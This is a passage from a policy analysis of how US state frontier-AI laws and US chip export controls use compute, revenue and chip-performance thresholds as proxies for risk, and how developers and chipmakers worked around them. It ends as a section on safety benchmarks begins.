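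| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | Prevent catastrophic harm | Submit a safety plan, keep a means of shutdown, accept liability | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Make catastrophic risks from the most advanced models public, without burdening smaller companies | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; report serious incidents within 15 days | Enacted September 2025, in force |
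| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Much the same | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents; register with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Much the same, with outside checks | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed July 2026; registration from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The compute threshold gives developers a good deal of certainty. A company can tell from its own plans whether it will cross 10^26 operations, and the California and New York laws apply as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take that far.

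Most obviously, the compute and revenue thresholds don't measure danger. The state laws do define catastrophic risk, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. But the laws use this definition only to specify what developers of frontier models should assess, not to decide which models count as frontier models. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and found that it gave expert-level help with nerve agents, none of the three laws would require the company to tell anyone.

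Specialised models also fall outside the laws, which define a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Evo 2 produces only DNA sequences, so it would probably not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

The word "frontier" also lost its relative meaning when the laws tied it to a fixed compute threshold. A handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but that should grow to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to projections in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Unless the threshold changes, all of those 200 will legally be frontier models, though few will be among the most advanced of their time.

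### What the revenue test does

Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report on each new model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, but it need not contain anything about safety testing. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and tell the state about risks from their internal use of a model. New York's main penalty clause, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general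 business law* (2026), also applies only to large frontier developers, so it provides no fine for smaller ones that neglect their duties under the law.

Revenue is easy to check, and counting affiliates' revenue prevents a technology company from avoiding the revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

In SB 53, revenue stands for a developer's resources. The law tells state officials to keep the definition of a large frontier developer up to date "so that it applies to well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is a reasonable proxy for resources in an established business but a poor one in a start-up funded by investors. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion that year with no product to sell. Whether it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP is not public. If it did so while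 still earning nothing, it would be a well-resourced frontier developer in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 would not class it as a large one. It would then have to publish only basic information about a model it released, such as the release date.

Outsiders may also know little about a laboratory of this kind, because no customers use its models. The revenue test exempts it from the duty to report on internal use, even though that duty would matter most for such a laboratory.

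The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Sales in this industry can multiply within a year, and a developer might release several models in the meantime.

The revenue test misses some dangerous developers in order to spare small firms. It may miss few at present, since anyone who can pay for 10^26 operations is seldom small, but that also weakens the case for the test. The compute threshold already exempts student projects and ordinary start-ups, so the revenue test exempts only companies that have trained, or are training, a model on a scale that few in the world have reached.

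### Training cost and copied models

New York's legislature first used spending to measure a developer's resources. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A "large developer" had to have trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on training them. A start-up with rich investors and no revenue could have met that test.

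The bill required a developer to price the final training run at the average published rate for renting cloud computing in the United States when the run began, so a company with its own cheap chips could not use its low costs to avoid coverage. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, called this definition of cost "as clear and generous as one could hope" and expected the $100 million test to be the one that mattered in practice.

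Which test would have been harder to meet depends on the price of computing. The two coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours. The table shows what happens as the price falls.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute at which a model meets both tests |
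|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

At $2 an hour, the cost test has no effect because every model above 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million. Once the price drops below $1.44, a model needs more than 10^26 FLOP to meet the cost test, so the effective compute threshold rises without an amendment to the law. Faster chips at the same hourly price have the same effect.

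As with the EU threshold, a rising threshold suits a legislature that wants to track the leading developers, but not one that wants to cover every model above a given level of ability. Even for the first purpose, chip prices may not fall as fast as those developers expand.

The first RAISE Act also contained the only attempt in these laws to address distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The Act treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its parent was one and the compute used to distill it cost more than $5 million. The student model in the previous section's example took 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that compute costs $6.4 million, so the clause would have covered the model if its parent was above the main threshold. At $1.50, it costs $4.8 million, and the clause would not have covered the model.

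The clause also counted a distilled model only if its capabilities were "similar or equivalent" to the parent's, which takes judgement. A developer working from somebody else's model might not know whether the parent had crossed 10^26 operations, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used in training. And the clause covered only "supervised" techniques, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so it arguably left out reinforcement learning in which a larger model grades a smaller one's attempts.

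A bigger gap was that the Act's duties applied only to large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million on one distilled copy of a leading model would have produced a frontier model but had no duties under the Act. The clause would still have been useful, but mainly for bringing in smaller models from companies the Act already covered, such as the cheap versions that leading developers sell alongside their flagships.

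Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the cost test for models, and replaced the spending test for companies with California's revenue test.

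A less noticed change removed the first version's ban on a large developer releasing a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban was the vaguest clause in the bill, but also the only one that prohibited what the legislature was worried about. Like Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed rule, it addressed the danger directly, and the compute and spending tests limited whom it applied to. The amended Act requires a large frontier developer to publish its own framework and comply with it. It also lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

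### The definitions applied to real models

Developers rarely say how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it from published details or from what they can learn about the hardware. The results below concern only the 10^26 test, which is the same in all three states.

| Model | Public evidence on training compute | Frontier model under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, unless the estimate is five times too high |
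| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | OpenAI gives no figure; probably more than GPT-5 | Undeterminable |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | OpenAI gives no figure; probably less than GPT-4.5 | Undeterminable |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | About 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | About 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | About 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

The two OpenAI models show the clearest mismatch between training compute and capability. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 as the company's leading model and was better at most things, yet Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that it had probably taken less compute to train. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it could gain more from extensive reasoning training on a smaller model than from an even larger initial run. The state laws count the original run and any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications"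 that follow, which includes reasoning training, so GPT-5 probably used less compute under their definition too.

If Epoch is right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, no compute threshold, at 10^26 or any other level, would cover GPT-5 and leave out GPT-4.5. Some thresholds would cover only GPT-4.5, the older and weaker model. This is only one pair of models, and over a wide enough range, more compute still tends to mean more ability. But a law about the frontier has to distinguish between models near the top, which differ little in compute but a lot in method.

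The duties attach to models as well as to companies, so some of them may not apply to a given OpenAI model even if another model makes OpenAI a large frontier developer. A framework has to cover the developer's "frontier models", and a report is required before release only for a frontier model. California and Illinois merely encourage developers to report safety incidents involving smaller models. A covered company could therefore release its best model without having to report on it, if that model isn't a frontier model. The practical loss is modest while the leading companies publish safety reports anyway, and a company may prefer to treat all its main products as covered. But the laws were written to avoid relying on such voluntary action.

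The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are easier to classify. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 3 per cent of the threshold, and R1 is at about 4 per cent, so even large errors in these estimates would not put either model over it. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so these models are exempt only because of their compute, not their location.

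Suppose a company takes an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it using little computing power. The new model is a frontier model, because its total includes the original training. In California and New York, the company still isn't a frontier developer, because the definition covers only the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits those words and defines a developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the specification. This most likely means the same as California's definition, but the wording leaves some room for argument.

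### Newsom's objection to size

Governor Newsom had criticised this approach before he signed a law that used it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by the cost and amount of computation or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

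Some of the bill's supporters didn't believe him. The blogger Zvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill with a lower threshold, or none. That is probably true, but Newsom's argument about size could be sound whatever his motives were.

A rule based on actual risk would require an assessment before training, when there is no model to test. If the law waits until the model exists, the developer will already have spent the money and have every reason to release the result, somebody may have stolen the parameters, and the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. Someone would also need a cheaper test to decide which of the many thousands of new models each year deserve an expensive assessment.

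Newsom's alternatives are also proxies. Whether a company uses a model in hiring or medicine is a fair indication of the risk of discrimination or misdiagnosis. It indicates little about whether someone at home could get a chatbot's help with a pathogen, because a regulator would not list home use in advance as a high-risk setting.

SB 53 partly answered the veto by using compute only as a first filter, to decide who has to make an assessment. If the threshold wrongly catches a model, its developer now has to spend some staff time on a report, whereas under SB 1047 it might have faced a lawsuit. This makes half of Newsom's complaint, that the threshold would catch too many models, much weaker.

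The findings in California's SB 53 concede that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need another law. The legislature knew that its compute and revenue thresholds would miss these developers and chose to postpone the problem. The law is more candid about this than most statutes, but a concession in the findings gives officials no power to act if the risk appears.

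### Who can change the numbers

Executive Order 14110 was the easiest of these measures to update and to abolish. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and revise them regularly, which required no vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates its rescission to 20 January 2025, the day the new president took office. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027 but kept the $100 million threshold in the statute.

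The three state laws that passed are harder to change. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to enact. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report from 2028 with any recommended updates. The office can also write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, but it probably can't change a number in the statute. Illinois's emergency management agency must produce a similar report from 2029, also with any recommended updates.

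California gives its reviewers the most guidance. They must consider whether a developer can tell before training if a definition will cover it, how simple the question is to answer, and whether an outsider can verify the answer. These are sensible criteria for a legal proxy, but they heavily favour compute over any test of capability, so the reviewers may end up choosing the kind of number they are supposed to be questioning. They are also instructed to make "frontier model" apply to models that are actually at the frontier, which weighs against relying on compute. Given the GPT-5 comparison, they will have trouble satisfying both demands.

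Because the three states' definitions match, a developer can currently determine once whether all three laws cover it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as part of a state-driven national standard. The duties already differ, however. Only Illinois requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If California raised its threshold, the definitions would differ too, until the other two legislatures made the same change. Each state therefore has a reason to keep its threshold even when it no longer identifies dangerous developers.

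### The federal alternative

The Trump administration would prefer a single federal law. Its December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presents a national policy as a matter of American leadership in AI. Pozza, Scott and White describe New York's law as in tension with the administration's push to replace the patchwork of state rules. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act three days after the order appeared in the Federal Register, and Illinois followed the next summer.

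The state laws make some allowance for federal rules. A developer can meet the incident-reporting duties in California or New York by following a federal standard that state officials have recognised as at least equivalent. Illinois allows this for its whole Act, but only if the federal standard includes comparable independent audits. California's reviewers must also align their definitions with any in federal law or regulation, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

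Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is mainly about cybersecurity but also creates a category of "covered frontier models". The order sets no compute figure, according to Crowell & Moring. Instead, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* explains. The order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

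Having an agency designate frontier models using classified benchmarks brings "frontier" closer to its ordinary meaning. If the benchmarks are good, a model like GPT-5 would qualify because of what it can do, and so would a cheap distilled copy that performed as well. But this approach loses what made compute attractive to the states, because developers cannot work out in advance whether the agency will designate their models, and outsiders cannot check its decisions. Keeping the test classified may make it harder to game, but it also makes mistakes difficult to criticise.

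This uncertainty is tolerable because the order bars any mandatory clearance before release, so a developer that guesses wrongly has broken no law. If clearance were mandatory, developers could learn what the law required only after being accused of breaking it, as Montana's drivers could learn the speed limit only from the officer who had stopped them.

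## Chip export controls: performance scores standing for military and AI use

The United States also regulates AI through the chips that developers use to train and run models. Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical objects that have to cross a border and only a few companies design the best ones. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send China any chip that scores above certain limits. The score is a proxy for what the buyer could do with the chip. The United States had already tried this approach with supercomputers.

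### The supercomputer limits

In the 1990s, the US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 it set the limit at 195. Commercial computers made outside the United States soon passed that speed, so the limit cost American companies sales without keeping computers from anyone. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, to 20,000, 28,000 and finally 85,000, which was 436 times the 1991 limit.

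These increases kept up with the speed of single computers, but by the late 1990s buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Forty computers scoring 2,200 MTOPS each would have a combined score of 88,000, above even the final limit, yet none would need a licence. The cluster would lose some speed in the links between computers, but a buyer could add more computers to compensate.

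Changing the MTOPS limit would not have solved this problem, because MTOPS rated one machine at a time, while the danger depended on how much computing power a buyer could assemble. A higher limit let buyers build clusters from faster computers, and a limit low enough to stop clusters would have banned exports of ordinary office machines that anyone could buy elsewhere. The government kept the metric until 2006, when it switched to a weighted count of trillions of floating-point operations per second. According to the article, the controls had been badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

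### How the present score works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the first rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022. Its stated purpose was to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence and surveillance. China's government works to remove the barriers between its civilian and military industries, so exporters have difficulty telling what a product is for. The rule therefore covered every buyer in China and used the chip's performance to decide which sales needed a licence. The department would deny most applications by default.

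A chip's high performance score is a proxy for usefulness in advanced AI, which is a proxy for military use. The link to military use is weak because powerful chips can also have civilian uses, such as recommending videos for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and some military AI may not need them. A program that recognises targets for a drone, for example, may be small enough to train on a few modest chips.

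The score is now called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, and shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the manufacturer calculates TPP for every bit length the chip supports and uses the highest result. Only speeds on "dense" data count. Some chips run up to twice as fast on data with zeros in certain positions, and manufacturers often advertise that higher speed.

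For three chips from Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, the calculation at 16 bits is:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice as many as at 16 bits, but its score is 4,992 in both cases. Because the score is speed multiplied by bit length, a manufacturer cannot change it by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision.

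The October 2022 rule used an almost identical score, with a limit of 4,800, and added a second condition. The chip's interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A large training run divides its work among thousands of chips that constantly send each other results, so a fast chip with slow links is less useful for training. This condition was an improvement on MTOPS, which did not measure how well a machine worked in a group. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the licence requirement by keeping either figure below its threshold.

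### Redesigning chips to fit the rule

The A100 met both conditions narrowly, with a score of 4,992 and an interconnect bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022, a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but was legal to sell because its interconnect bandwidth was 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it announced the H800, an H100 that was also legal to sell because its interconnect bandwidth had been cut from 900 GB/s to 400.

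| Chip | TPP | TPP per mm² | Interconnect | Memory bandwidth | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Licence required from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Free until October 2023 |
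| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department announced a revision that dropped the interconnect condition. It had concluded that the redesigned chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted by CSET). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links, which stopped exports of the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives 17 November as the effective date, but the government told Nvidia in late October that the restrictions on its main data-centre chips applied immediately.

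Without the interconnect condition, the department still faced the problem that had made MTOPS ineffective. A buyer could get around the 4,800 limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller" chips, as quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*.

Lowering the limit to 1,600 would have caught those smaller chips, but also gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control. The revision therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Newer designs fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre, so density roughly separates new technology from old. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 815 mm², which gives a density of about 2.5, so it still needs no licence. If Nvidia cut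 an H100 into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of only 3,958, but its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence.

| Data-centre chip | Requirement for China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Full licence, usually denied |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually denied |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Expedited licence, with an application at least 25 days before shipping |
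| TPP of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Expedited licence, with an application at least 25 days before shipping |
| Anything else | None under these limits |

The limits apply to a circuit board as a whole, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by mounting several small chips on one board. The rules are less strict for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip that scores above 4,800, needed only an expedited licence.

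Nvidia responded with the H20, which went on sale in China in early 2024. Its TPP of 2,368 is below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2, so it fell into the last row of the table. Another 32 points of TPP, or 1.4 per cent, would have put it in the expedited tier. Nvidia built it on the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but switched off much of the arithmetic hardware, which lowered the density because the formula still counts the whole area. Since interconnect bandwidth no longer affected a chip's classification, Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s.

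This is an unusually pure case of adversarial Goodhart, because a company designed each product around the published limit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the H20 could be sold without restriction for more than a year.

### What the score leaves out

TPP measures arithmetic performance, but a chip that generates text often spends most of its time waiting for data. To produce each token, it has to read the model's parameters from memory, at a speed limited by its memory bandwidth. The H20's bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s), 19 per cent higher than the H100's.

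Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, so that it fills 70 gigabytes of memory. At about two operations per parameter, each token takes 140 billion operations. For a single user, the minimum times are:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Arithmetic | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |
| Maximum tokens per second | about 48 | about 57 |

The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to do the arithmetic, but it still generates text faster because arithmetic is such a small part of the work. A score that rates the H100 6.7 times higher is therefore a poor guide to how fast the two chips generate text.

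Whether the H20 is a good chip for running a model depends on how the model is run. Its advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. The H100 is also much faster at processing a long prompt, since it can work on all the tokens together. But a chip must also store and read back a record of each user's conversation. That record grows with the length of the text, so long chains of reasoning make memory speed matter more again, which helps the H20.

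The H20 is much weaker than the H800 for ordinary training. A buyer would need about 13,700 H20s to match the arithmetic performance of 2,048 H800s, so the 2023 limits did hinder the activity they targeted. But reasoning training involves generating a lot of text, because the model attempts each problem many times. As developers do more of it, a chip that is good at generating text becomes more useful for training.

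In December 2024, the Commerce Department introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that gives these chips their speed, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain memory for their own chips, but did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20 with the memory already attached.

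### DeepSeek and the H800

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best evidence that the 2022 limits were badly chosen. It was competitive with leading American models of the time. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to be legal under the 2022 rule, in about 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous use.

The slower links did make training harder for DeepSeek, though they did not prevent it. Its engineers limited the number of servers the model could send each token's data to, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

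DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, which had already stopped sales of the H800. It does show that when regulators close a gap late, buyers keep the chips they bought in the meantime, which remain useful for years. It does not show that China no longer needed better chips. The 2.79 million hours cover only the official training of V3, not the earlier research and experiments, and outsiders cannot verify the figure. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek also benefited from a decline in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which weakens any limit on hardware, however well the limit measures a chip.

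### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had thus begun to regulate both features that the 2023 score left out. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the government imposed the requirement.

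In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences after all, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed. JD Supra reports that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X for a 25 per cent fee.

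The rule implementing this took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the department reviews applications case by case, without presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia had adapted its chips to earlier limits in 2022 and 2023, but the government seems to have chosen these limits with existing products in mind. The MI325X, for example, falls under both, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from the data-centre services company Introl.

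The new rule is harder to game. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Sales of a chip to China also may not exceed half of its sales to American users, so a chip made only for China, like the A800 or H20, could not be sold there under the rule.

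Whether the limits are effective depends on their purpose. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 43 per cent more memory bandwidth, so licensing its sale fits poorly with the aim of keeping such computing power from China's military. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The cap on sales and the requirement that American customers come first fit that commercial aim better than the military one.

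### Smuggling, vetting and rented chips

Some failures of the controls, such as smuggling, have nothing to do with the score. The H100 is already far above every limit, so a better formula would not have kept smuggled ones out of China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, they had as much arithmetic capacity as about 936,000 H20s. The range is too wide to say whether smuggling or redesigned chips did more to weaken the controls.

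Licensing depends on vetting, which can also fail. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the department cleared a company called New Matrix to buy H200s, although The New York Times found its listed address empty and its owners linked to a restricted investment firm. The chip's score was irrelevant to that decision. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either.

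Renting chips was a larger gap in the controls, and for years it appeared to be legal. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could pay to use one in a Malaysian data centre. The October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether that included renting out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The department now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered such rentals. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

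A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rentals. Exporters need a licence for chips above the 2023 limits if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share workloads count as one. The rule applies even if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. It also requires licences for exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

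This new limit adds up a customer's chips, which the supercomputer controls failed to do, instead of rating each chip alone. It equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate DeepSeek reported for its H800s, that many chips could train V3 in about five months. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of two data centres, provided the centres were not linked.

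The new limit also counts only arithmetic performance, so it treats 750 H200s as equal to 750 H100s even though the H200 has faster memory. Ten months earlier, the January rule had begun to count memory bandwidth. An exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, addresses one way the limit covers too much, but it requires someone to find out how customers use the chips, which the performance score was meant to make unnecessary.

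### Whether the controls worked anyway

Defenders of the controls can accept most of this criticism. A restriction that companies partly evade can still raise costs and limit supply. Each redesigned chip was worse than the original at something, and Chinese developers had to spend money and engineering time to make up for it. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to using less training compute than its leading competitors.

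Estimates of total computing power also support the defence. In a 2025 Epoch AI data set, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15 per cent, although the data covered only a fraction of these machines. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

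These figures do not isolate the effect of the chip limits, because American companies also spend far more on data centres and separate controls on chip-making equipment hold back Huawei's production. The figures also measure how much computing power China has, not what its military does with it. CSET called the effect on China's military AI an open question in 2023, and none of the later estimates settles it. There is a fairly strong case that the controls limited China's computing power, but it is still mostly an inference that they served their stated military purpose.

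China's policy has since made the effect harder to judge. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese chips, had not approved large-scale imports (Reuters reporting carried in Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

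Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. As of December 2026, companies can still apply for licences under the January rule, and the department is taking comments on the rental rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the new limit have until mid-February to obtain a licence. At least for the H200, China now restricts supply more tightly than the United States does.

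## Safety benchmarks: test scores standing for safety

A benchmark tests an AI model's outputs on a fixed set of items, so its score ought to be a closer proxy for danger than training compute or chip performance, which describe what goes into the model. A safety benchmark is one whose score people offer as a measure of how safe a model is.

### Where rules rely on scores

Under Article 51(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, benchmarks are one way to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities, whereas exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A high score stands for being among the most capable models, which the Act treats as a sign of risk. Benchmarks are also among the criteria in Annex XIII for designating models below the threshold. According to *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, they "should be strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated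 systemic risk.

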